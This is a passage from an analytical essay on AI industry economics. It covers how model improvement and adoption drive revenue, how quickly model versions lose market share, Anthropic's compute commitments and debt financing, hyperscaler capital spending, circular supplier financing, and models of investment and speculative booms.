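Separating these explanations requires a change in compute unrelated to demand, such as a construction delay at one company's data center. If that company's sales then fell behind those of a rival with no delay, compute was probably the limit. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn of 2026. If its compute capacity kept growing during those months, a compute shortage is unlikely to be the reason.

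A modeler who reads the constant ratio as an elasticity of 1 from compute to revenue may make the feedback loop too strong, because the ratio may partly reflect companies spending revenue on compute. The model's investment equation will already include that effect.

### Better models and wider adoption

You and Bye divide revenue growth into progress, in which better models do more, and diffusion, in which more people use what models can already do. Diffusion normally slows after a few years, as a product runs out of new customers. If AI models stopped improving, revenue would probably keep growing for a while and then level off. You and Bye think that if the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion and progress then stopped in August 2027, diffusion alone would eventually make AI a trillion-dollar industry.

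Better models can also start new waves of adoption. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and then about threefold in 2024. Revenue growth surged again after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when coding agents became good enough for many more customers. According to You and Bye, this surge may fade in the same way unless models cross another threshold, such as handling large projects or automating office work outside programming.

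Customer numbers are little help in separating the two sources of growth. TMTPost reports that 11,900 customers each pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year. Together they must pay at least $1.2 billion, but that is only about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and many of them may have signed up because the models improved.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. After adjusting for capability, speed and other features, prices fell by 71 percent a year. If customers had kept buying the same level of capability, usage would have had to grow 3.4-fold a year to keep revenue constant. But the average price paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year, because customers kept switching to more capable models. They spent much of the saving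 on better AI, which suggests that progress supported revenue as well as wider use.

### How quickly a model version loses its market

Zhang and colleagues used the same data to measure how long a model stays valuable. They reconstructed OpenRouter's weekly sales from 437 archived copies of its web pages and, for recent weeks, from its official data feed. They estimated each model version's revenue by multiplying the tokens sold by the list price, then calculated its share of all paid revenue on the platform. They matched these sales with capability scores based on tests by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking organization. The dataset covers 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

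A model version's weights do not change after release, so any loss of value comes from changes in the market. Zhang and colleagues measured each version's revenue share from its fourth week on sale, to exclude the period when customers are still trying out a new model. They defined frontier versions as those in the top tenth for capability at launch. The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty. After a year, it kept about 4 percent of its original share.

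How quickly the share of usage fell depended on the kind of work. It halved in nine weeks in programming, which makes up half of the classified traffic, and in 29 weeks in role-play. In translation, it did not fall during the first year. An economy-wide model that applied the programming rate to every task would therefore overestimate the losses.

Zhang and colleagues worked out which AI model versions gained the share that others lost, assuming that older versions' appeal stays constant. Newer versions from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third. Price cuts had almost no effect. The estimate for rivals rests on only 28 frontier versions that were still on sale after a year, and it falls to two thirds under another definition of the frontier. The timing of releases cannot show which versions took the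 share, because comparable rivals appear so often. A version's share typically fell by about 23 percent in the four weeks after a comparable release, and by 21 percent in the rare months without one.

They explain the decline with a model of customer choice. The rate at which an unchanged version loses share is:

rate of loss = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here s is the version's current share, g is the growth in rivals' capability, and θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability. Zhang and colleagues estimate θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability, so a one-standard-deviation advantage multiplies a version's share by about 15. In programming, θ is about 3 and capability grows by about one standard deviation a year, so the formula predicts a loss of about 6 percent a week. The measured loss is about 8 percent. Across the twelve kinds of use, the predictions are close to the measured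 rates on average, although the formula wrongly predicts a decline in translation.

In this model, a developer's share of revenue depends on its capability relative to rivals. If all developers' newest models improve equally, their shares stay the same, and revenue grows only if customers spend more in total. The AI Futures Project's curve uses absolute capability, so it does not account for whether a company is pulling ahead of its rivals or keeping up with them. Evidence from one company's success may therefore overstate how much revenue the whole industry would gain from the same improvement.

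OpenRouter's customers also switch models more easily than most, because they are mainly application developers who can do so by editing one line of text. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly. The data also leave out consumer products such as ChatGPT, where an old model may lose users even faster because the AI company usually moves everyone to the new one at once.

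### Recovering the cost of development

A model version's share can fall without its sales falling if the market grows. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than it had after launch. But OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers did. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the platform had grown at the developers' pace, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

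Whether a model version can pay for itself therefore depends largely on how fast the market grows. Suppose a version earns $100 million a week at its peak, keeps 40 percent of that after paying for inference, and loses 96 percent of its market share each year. In a market of constant size, it would contribute about $650 million toward its development cost over its lifetime. If the market tripled every year, it would contribute about $1 billion. If the market grew fast enough to keep the version's revenue steady until retirement, typically after sixteen months, it would contribute about $2.8 billion. A slowdown in AI spending would reduce sales of new models and leave developers less time to recover the cost of existing ones.

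Some development spending holds its value longer, because developers carry the knowledge, data and methods they gain into their next models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this accumulated capability loses about 40 to 50 percent of its value a year, compared with 96 percent for a version. They calculate that 75 to 86 percent of investment in versions only replaces value that older versions have lost.

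No developer discloses how much of its budget goes into short-lived versions. If only final training runs count, the share was about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The other work may remain useful for longer, but a company can earn money from it only by releasing another model, which will face the same competition.

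## How does revenue turn into investment?

A company can buy chips with its revenue or with money from investors and lenders who expect revenue later. Models of this feedback loop therefore need an investment rule, an equation that sets how much a company or an economy spends on compute each year. The rules differ mainly in how far ahead the spender looks.

### Four investment rules

Solow's model has the simplest rule, in which investment is a fixed share, s, of output:

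I = s × Y

Applied to an AI company, the rule assumes that the company spends the same share of revenue on compute every year, whatever it expects to earn later, and never raises outside money. Suppose each dollar's worth of chips brings in $1 of revenue a year, the company spends 60 percent of its revenue on new chips, and 30 percent of its stock of chips drops out of use each year. The stock then grows by 0.6 × 1 − 0.3, or 30 percent a year. To quadruple the stock in a year at the same prices, each dollar's worth of chips would have to bring in $5.50.

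Davidson's 2023 model lets the share of world output spent on AI grow at a rate the user sets. Once AI can do a certain fraction of tasks, investors in the model recognize its value, and the share grows faster until it reaches a ceiling. To use invented numbers, if the economy grows 3 percent a year and the share grows 20 percent, spending on AI grows 24 percent. If recognition raises the share's growth to 50 percent, spending grows 55 percent. This is a simple way to represent a change in expectations, but the change depends only on what AI can do, so investors don't wait for profits or pull back after a bad year.

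*GATE* has no preset path. Its planner divides each year's world output between consumption and four kinds of investment: chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner values consumption with the formula:

value = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, and η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The value of one more dollar is c^(−η). If AI will make people ten times richer, a dollar then is worth a tenth as much as a dollar now when η is 1, and a hundredth as much when η is 2. To be worthwhile, a dollar spent on chips today must return more than $10 of later consumption in the first case and more than $100 in the second, even before the planner discounts the future for other reasons. Expecting rapid growth raises the return on chips, but it also makes people less willing to give up consumption now to buy them.

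AI revenue doesn't affect this decision. The planner can draw on all of world output, and it knows exactly when AI will be able to do each task. *GATE* offers two options that make the planner more cautious.

One option represents companies that cannot capture all the benefits of their research because other companies also learn from it. The planner divides its research spending by a number ξ when it estimates the effect on efficiency. The printed formula for the effect of an extra dollar omits a factor of 1/ξ, and used as printed, it would make research look more rewarding. With that factor restored, setting ξ to 2 lowers the perceived gain from an extra research dollar by only 9 percent at the default λ of 0.14. The planner never corrects its underestimate, even when research turns out better than it expected.

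The other option makes the planner unsure how far automation will go. The planner assigns probabilities to several curves that link compute to the share of tasks AI can do. The curves are identical at first, but all except one level off before AI can do everything. Suppose the planner gives equal probability to curves that stop at 30 percent, 60 percent and 100 percent. When AI passes 30 percent of tasks, the probability of full automation rises from a third to a half, and when AI passes 60 percent it rises to 1. The planner invests less at first and more as full automation looks more likely. Because the true curve always reaches 100 percent, the planner's confidence can only rise, so this option can simulate a delayed boom but not investors discovering that they were too optimistic.

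The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has no investment rule, and the forecasters enter the path of compute themselves. They can slow its growth to reflect limits on investment, chip production or energy. With one forecaster's settings, the model gives a 43 percent chance that AI goes from automating all of a company's coding to far exceeding human experts within three years. In his own judgment the chance is 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware production and of the wider economy.

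### What the labs spend and earn

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's compute spending has not been a fixed share of its revenue. According to figures Epoch AI collected, compute cost the company about 150 percent of its revenue in 2025 but less than 60 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A rule that held the share at its 2025 level would have predicted about $26 billion of compute spending for that quarter, but the actual figure was nearly $10 billion.

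The share fell because sales grew faster than the company could add compute or chose to add it. OpenAI's share is higher. Its planned compute spending of about $50 billion for 2026 roughly equals its annualized revenue in the autumn, which leaves nothing for salaries or other costs unless investors pay for them.

Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on compute. The second-quarter figures in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, support this, with revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion. But Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives first-half costs of $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and development. These total $12.1 billion against revenue of $16.3 billion, or about $1.35 of revenue for every dollar of costs. The two-to-one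 ratio may leave out some of the research compute.

Paying for compute from current sales is also more expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan reports the company's explanation that compute costs significantly more under short-term commitments than under multi-year contracts. A company can therefore wait for the revenue and pay more for compute, or sign a long contract before the revenue exists.

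By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion under long-term contracts, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), about $213.8 billion of this is in contracts that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions, and only $69.8 billion of the total falls due in the twelve months after September. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for two years of payments at that rate.

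A company never has to repay the money it raises by selling shares. In November 2026, Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its initial public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together, this $117.6 billion would pay for about three years of compute at the third quarter's rate of spending, or about fourteen months if compute spending keeps quadrupling every year.

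### Nearly $50 billion of loans

Borrowing is the most direct way to turn expected revenue into chips. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, more than five times its annualized revenue of under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the program: $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips and about $15.2 billion for the data centers to house them.

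A separate company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money for the chips Anthropic uses. The lenders are investors led by funds that Apollo manages, with Blackstone and several global banks. AI XPV Platform buys more than one gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips.

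The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the systems arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The amount they have lent therefore stays close to the value of the installed chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the debt. The loans come in three groups, called tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom guarantee |
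|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding, and the chips sold for $20 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive the $20 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the chips sold for $32 billion, A1 and A2 would be repaid in full without Broadcom's help, and the B lenders would recover $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. Broadcom could take over the lease instead of having the chips sold. Its liability is reportedly capped at $29 billion, so the A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the chips were nearly worthless or Broadcom failed too.

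The interest rate gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B is a rough upper limit on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because A2 lenders would charge less than B lenders anyway for being repaid first. On $24 billion, the gap comes to $660 million of interest a year. The B lenders accepted the risk of an Anthropic default with only the chips as security.

The data center loans have a similar structure. Five project companies borrowed to build the sites. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the sites and supply them to Anthropic.

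| Site | Developer | Capacity for computing equipment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

Fluidstack's rent repays these loans, and Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf. TeraWulf has promised to fund the completion of the buildings. Fluidstack's initial lease on each building runs for ten years.

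Despite Google's support, the Lake Mariner loan pays 7.75 percent, much more than the A2 tranche. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support. Chips can start earning rent soon after delivery, but a data center has to be built first.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI compute. The evidence is a little weaker than the comparison of $50 billion with $9 billion suggests, because some lenders committed after Anthropic's sales had risen. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which covers an agreement from April 2026, describes the chip loan as still unconfirmed. You and Bye report that Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so it was probably above $27 billion when the largest loan closed.

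The structure may also be hard to expand. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone call the chip loan the first in a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs through 2028. If the platform needed as much debt per gigawatt as the first deal, 20 gigawatts would require nearly $700 billion in debt for chips alone, and guarantees in the same proportion would total nearly $600 billion. A guarantee has value only while lenders believe the guarantor could pay. Epoch AI expects later loans to become cheaper as lenders see the early ones repaid, which would reduce the need for guarantees but take time.

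### Why current revenue is a poor guide

The loans show that an investment rule based on current revenue can fail when revenue is growing fast. If Anthropic's lease repays the whole chip debt in five equal yearly payments at about 6 percent interest, each payment is about $8.2 billion. That was nearly all of the company's annualized revenue when it announced the program, but about a tenth of annualized revenue by the end of October 2026.

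A rule that limited compute spending to, say, 60 percent of current revenue would have allowed Anthropic about $5.4 billion a year for all its compute in November 2025. The lease alone would have exceeded that limit. The lenders were lending against expected revenue, which can grow or shrink much faster than actual revenue. They had to judge whether revenue would be high enough when the payments came due, and what they could recover if it was not.

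Of the four rules, the planner in *GATE* comes closest to this behavior because it invests according to future benefits. But *GATE* acknowledges that its model has no interest rates, so it can't be compared with the 5.75 and 8.5 percent these lenders charged. The model also has no guarantors. Davidson's rule can reproduce the jump in spending after investors recognize AI's value, but only if the modeler already knows when the jump will happen and how large it will be.

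Under a more realistic rule for a single company, expected revenue over the life of the chips would determine how much compute the company wants, and lenders' and shareholders' confidence would determine how much of it the company can pay for in advance. Current revenue would still matter, because it is lenders' best evidence about future revenue. A surprisingly good year would then raise investment by much more than the extra sales could pay for.

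### The cloud companies' cash

Large cloud companies own much of the compute that the labs use. They have so far paid for most of their expansion from their own profits, but their spending is outgrowing that source. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the cash capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests any, was growing about 23 percent. These rates are based on company filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026.

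On these trends, capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow rises by 38 percent a year (1.70 / 1.23 = 1.38). The share was about half in the third quarter of 2024 and reaches 100 percent around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued for another year, the companies would need 38 cents from other sources for every dollar of operating cash flow. The assumption that investment is a fixed share of income therefore fits the cloud companies as poorly as it fits Anthropic.

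The companies reach this point at different times. When Epoch AI did the analysis, Oracle had already passed it and Amazon was passing it. If the trends continue, Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. The combined date could shift by a quarter or so depending on which data the trend includes and whether it is seasonally adjusted. The calculation also assumes that cash flow will keep growing as it has in the past, and does not test whether all the new data centers will earn enough to raise it.

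Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30 percent to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, but its free cash flow, which is what remains after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Amazon therefore spent 99 percent of its operating cash flow on capital expenditure, up from about 77 percent a year earlier.

All five companies remain profitable, partly because depreciation lowers profits more gradually than capital expenditure uses up cash. They can also raise money by selling shares, as Alphabet recently did for $85 billion, or by issuing bonds, as Amazon has, The Decoder reports. Large leases are another source of financing (FactSet, 2026). Epoch AI's measure mostly leaves out these leases because companies pay little cash when they sign them. If companies are leasing a growing share of their capacity, their commitments are growing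 faster than the cash figures suggest.

Forecasts of this spending have been unreliable even a few months ahead. Analysts' consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* later put 2026 spending at $777 billion, compared with $416 billion in 2025. The consensus for 2027 is about $1.1 trillion, and it stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Analysts evidently expect the loop to stop accelerating at about the time the companies run out of their own cash. But the forecast may flatten only because analysts are reluctant to guess so far ahead.

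### Suppliers that fund their customers

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI lab, and the lab uses the money to buy chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip company reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of gross profit. But the $10 billion it invested has come back, so in effect it has exchanged chips that cost it $4 billion for shares in the lab. The sales figure is not evidence that anyone outside the two companies wants what the lab produces.

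Many of Anthropic's arrangements have this form. According to Augment, Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion and up to $20 billion more, and in the same agreement Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, according to Amazon's quarterly report, cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent them out.

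*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues against treating such spending as real demand. An ordinary investor wants a company to keep its computing costs down, but an investor that also supplies the computing earns more when those costs rise. The supplier can also set a high price for the lab's shares when it invests, and later investors start from that price. Grogan's main example is Amazon, which put $8 billion into Anthropic and valued its stake at $60.6 billion in February 2026, using its own models because the shares had no market price. Grogan argues that spending on training rose because it supported valuations, and that the whole structure was about to collapse.

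This argument fits the years up to 2025 fairly well. Anthropic's compute cost more than its revenue in 2025, so outside money had to pay for some of the compute. Amazon's $8 billion was also comparable to Anthropic's compute costs in this period, which were about $7.2 billion for 2023 and 2025 combined, excluding 2024.

By late 2026 the argument was much weaker. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute costs, and a single quarter of compute cost more than everything Amazon had invested by 2025. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can leave with little or no notice. They would have little reason to keep paying for a product they did not want. The public offering also gave the shares a market price. Suppliers provided only 22 percent of the money Anthropic raised that month, and they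 paid the same $83 a share as everyone else.

Some of the demand may still be circular. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are customers of Anthropic as well as its suppliers and investors, and its other customers may include start-ups that are spending investors' money. Even if demand is genuine today, there may not be enough of it in future to cover $895 billion of commitments. Because suppliers hold shares and give guarantees, a fall in Anthropic's sales would hurt them both as suppliers and as investors.

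Circular payments cancel out in a whole-economy model such as *GATE*, where the only cost is the output used to make the chips. In a model of separate companies, they can make the loop look stronger than it is. If the chip company's $10 billion of sales goes into a rule that sets next year's investment, the model counts the company's own money as new income, and the company can spend the same $10 billion again.

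## What happens when investment runs ahead of revenue?

A company that pays for chips in advance has to forecast its sales years ahead. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two. New chip factories take about two years to build. Over that time, a small error in expected growth compounds into a large error in forecast revenue.

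### Buying for threefold growth

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year, plans to spend 60 percent of its revenue on compute, and signs contracts two years ahead. It expects revenue to triple every year, to $90 billion, so it commits to $54 billion a year of compute. Revenue only doubles every year, to $40 billion, and the compute costs more than the company earns. The general rule is:

compute cost as a share of revenue = planned share × (expected growth / actual growth)^(years of lag)

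| Lag | Expected revenue | Actual revenue | Compute bill | Bill as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $30 billion | $20 billion | $18 billion | 90% |
| 2 years | $90 billion | $40 billion | $54 billion | 135% |
| 3 years | $270 billion | $80 billion | $162 billion | 203% |

This company's revenue has quadrupled in two years, a great success by ordinary standards, and will reach the expected $90 billion about 14 months late. But at the two-year mark, its compute costs $14 billion a year more than it earns. Even if the company orders no more compute, its revenue will take about five months to catch up with the compute bill, and investors or lenders will have to cover the difference until then. With a two-year lag, revenue would have to grow at least 2.3-fold a year to cover the compute.

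Amodei described the same risk with larger numbers. Anthropic began 2026 with annualized revenue of about $10 billion, which had been growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and the company could have ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match. Amodei said that if revenue came to $800 billion instead, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Fivefold growth instead of tenfold, or a delay of one year, would also bankrupt it. Anthropic therefore ordered less compute than it would need if revenue kept growing tenfold, and accepted that it might not be able to serve every customer.

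Patel objected that a competitor might buy the trillion dollars' worth of compute. Amodei replied that the extra compute would bring some advantage, but that the competitor might go bankrupt first. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, thinks most large companies have made the opposite choice. A profitable cloud company would lose money by spending too much, but it could lose its position by falling behind in AI, so each company invests heavily even though all of them would be safer if they all held back.

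Anthropic ended up buying too little compute. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $81 billion in the first ten months of 2026, close to the pace Amodei had declined to plan for. The company filled the gap with short-term compute, which cost $5 billion in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links this spending to the quarter's loss. Amodei had told Patel that AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. In the third quarter, Anthropic had underestimated demand but still made a loss, because it bought the extra compute at a higher price.

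### How exposed is Anthropic?

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of the company's purchase and lease obligations fall before the end of 2030. Customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June, according to Kahn, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its obligations.

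Anthropic's compute obligations up to 2030 average about $106 billion a year, more than its annualized revenue in October. But the company can draw on about $264 billion of cash, short-term investments and credit, including the money it raised in November. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year through 2030, revenue and these funds together would leave about $37 billion a year after paying for the compute. Other costs ran at about $30 billion a year in the third quarter. Anthropic could therefore just about meet its existing obligations through 2030 without any growth, though a lasting 10 percent fall in revenue would leave a gap.

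Revenue could fall even if demand for AI keeps growing. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers disliking several of its models and to a strong rival from OpenAI.

Some contracts would be easy to leave. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements between Anthropic and SpaceX that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and that either side can end with 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027. This right to end the agreements protects Anthropic if demand falls, but if demand stays high, SpaceX could withdraw the chips before the long-term capacity meant to replace them is ready.

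### How much revenue would justify the spending?

Analysts often ask how much revenue an investment needs to pay off. A simple version of the calculation is:

required yearly revenue = capital × (required return + depreciation) / margin

Wachter and Wachter use a required return of 15 percent and depreciation of 25 percent a year, which corresponds to a four-year life. Each dollar of capital therefore has to earn 40 cents a year. The five big American firms are forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026, which would have to earn $302 billion a year. If the margin, meaning the share of revenue left after all costs except the hardware and buildings, is 50 percent, the required revenue is $604 billion a year.

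| Change from the base case | Required yearly revenue |
|---|---|
| None (4-year life, 15% return, 50% margin) | $604 billion |
| 6-year life | $478 billion |
| 3-year life | $730 billion |
| 10% return | $529 billion |
| 25% return | $755 billion |
| 70% margin | $431 billion |
| 30% margin | $1,007 billion |
| All three favorable | $288 billion |
| All three unfavorable | $1,468 billion |

The answer varies by a factor of five, although every assumption in the table is plausible. It also covers only one year's spending. If the firms spend as much from 2024 to 2027 as Wachter and Wachter expect, nearly $2 trillion of the resulting capital will remain at the end of 2027 after depreciation. In the base case, that capital would require about $1.6 trillion of revenue a year.

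That is close to an estimate by the consulting firm Bain, which Goswami cites. Bain calculated in 2025 that planned investment would require $2 trillion of yearly AI revenue by 2030, and that the industry would fall $800 billion short. These totals are much larger than current AI sales, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because some of the spending pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and Meta earns money from chips that improve its advertising, which nobody records as AI revenue.

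The same formula applies to a single data center. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. At those costs, the base case requires about $16 billion a year in revenue, before staff and other costs. A six-year life and a 10 percent return lower this to $11 billion. Amodei's figure for the cost of a gigawatt, $10 billion to $15 billion a year, is similar. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $10.5 billion per gigawatt in 2025 would have fallen just short of covering its compute, even with the longer life and lower return.

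Amodei also expected the industry to build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly triple that each year, reaching perhaps 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At his prices, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. If demand arrived a year late, customers would pay for only 100 gigawatts in 2029.

Investors can also work backward from a company's valuation to the revenue it requires. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 50 to 60 percent a year from its October level. PitchBook estimates that the company would be worth 70 to 81 percent less if its margin were below 35 percent.

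### The productivity boom implied by investment

Wachter and Wachter reverse the calculation. They assume that the five big firms' investment is justified and work out how much more productive AI must have become. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else, with the production function given earlier. AI productivity, z, is normally constant, but in any year it may jump by a factor of e^ξ. Firms invest until the last dollar of capital is expected to earn the required return, r, plus depreciation, δ. Their desired capital is:

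K* = z × [α × Ω / (r + δ)]^(1/(1−α))

Ω equals 1 when no further jump in productivity is possible, and it rises with the probability of another jump because firms build some capacity in advance. If nothing else changes, desired capital grows by the same factor as productivity, whatever the required return, so doubling productivity doubles desired capital.

To measure that growth, Wachter and Wachter start from the $155 billion that the firms invested in 2022. If this only replaced worn-out capital at 25 percent a year, the firms had $620 billion of capital. Their investment from 2024 to 2027, including forecasts, totals $2,452 billion. That is enough to build and maintain a capital stock 2.69 times as large, or $1,669 billion. It would pay for one year's replacement of the old stock ($155 billion), the expansion (about $1,050 billion), and three years' replacement of the larger stock (about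 $1,250 billion). AI productivity must therefore have risen by a factor of about 2.7.

The result depends on spending that has not happened yet. Only a quarter of the $2,452 billion had been spent by the end of 2025, and 44 percent is an estimate for 2027, for which no firm had given formal guidance. If 2027 spending only matched the 2026 forecast, the factor would be 2.4. The factor is even more sensitive to the baseline. If half of the 2022 investment was unrelated to AI, and that half stayed constant, the factor would be 4.4. Assuming a six-year hardware life would lower the factor to 2.3. Wachter and Wachter also calculate the factor for each firm, and it ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

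They then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. The prospect of a jump is enough to raise desired capital by 78 percent in 2028, before anyone knows whether it will happen. The outcomes then diverge:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Total addition to GDP | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
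| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter choose the probabilities rather than estimating them. They use 50 percent because it represents maximum uncertainty about whether a jump will occur. For the years after 2030 they use 4 percent a year, based on the dividend growth that stock prices seem to imply.

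They also convert capital into power at $12.5 billion per gigawatt, which gives 141 gigawatts in the moderate scenario and about 1,020 in the singularity scenario. This rate appears to be a mistake, because the Amodei estimate they cite is a yearly cost. At Epoch AI's construction cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the range is 46 to 336 gigawatts.

The model is useful for checking whether a forecast is consistent with the big firms' spending. For example, someone who expects AI to raise productivity by only a few percent must believe that these firms are making an enormous mistake. The model cannot establish whether the firms are mistaken, because it assumes they are not. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, or that several firms may each be building for a market that only one can win. They write that the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital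 in history" if the boom does not arrive.

### Two equilibria

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, asks whether high share prices and heavy investment can justify each other. The model, by an economist at MIT, relies on Tobin's q, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. Capital grows according to:

growth rate of K = ψ × ln q − δ

When q is high, firms can create valuable assets cheaply, so they build more. The parameter ψ measures how strongly they respond.

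Normally, each addition to capital earns less than the one before. In Caballero's model, AI capital can do workers' tasks, so adding it is like adding workers, and the return stops falling for a while. It falls again once limits on data, computing power or companies' ability to reorganize prevent AI from taking on more tasks.

AI also shifts income from workers, who spend everything they earn, to owners of capital, who save more of their income as they get richer. More saving lowers the interest rate, R. Once the economy has settled down, the relationship is:

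R = ρ / (1 + θ × W)

W is the owners' wealth, ρ measures their impatience, and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 6 percent and θ is 0.2, raising wealth from 1 to 10 lowers the interest rate from 5 percent to 2 percent.

For some parameter values, the economy then has two stable equilibria. One has little capital, no AI and high interest rates. The other has a lot of capital, as much AI as the economy can use, and low interest rates. The economy can move from the first to the second if investors become optimistic. Share prices jump, firms invest, AI spreads, and wealth accumulates until interest rates fall. Future profits are worth more when interest rates are low, so the fall in rates eventually justifies the high share prices that started the boom.

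Interest rates stay fairly high early in the boom, while consumption is growing fast, and fall sharply only later, so investors must pay high prices for years before the low rates arrive. If they lose confidence during that time, share prices drop, investment collapses, and the economy returns to the first equilibrium, which proves the pessimists right even if nothing about the technology has changed.

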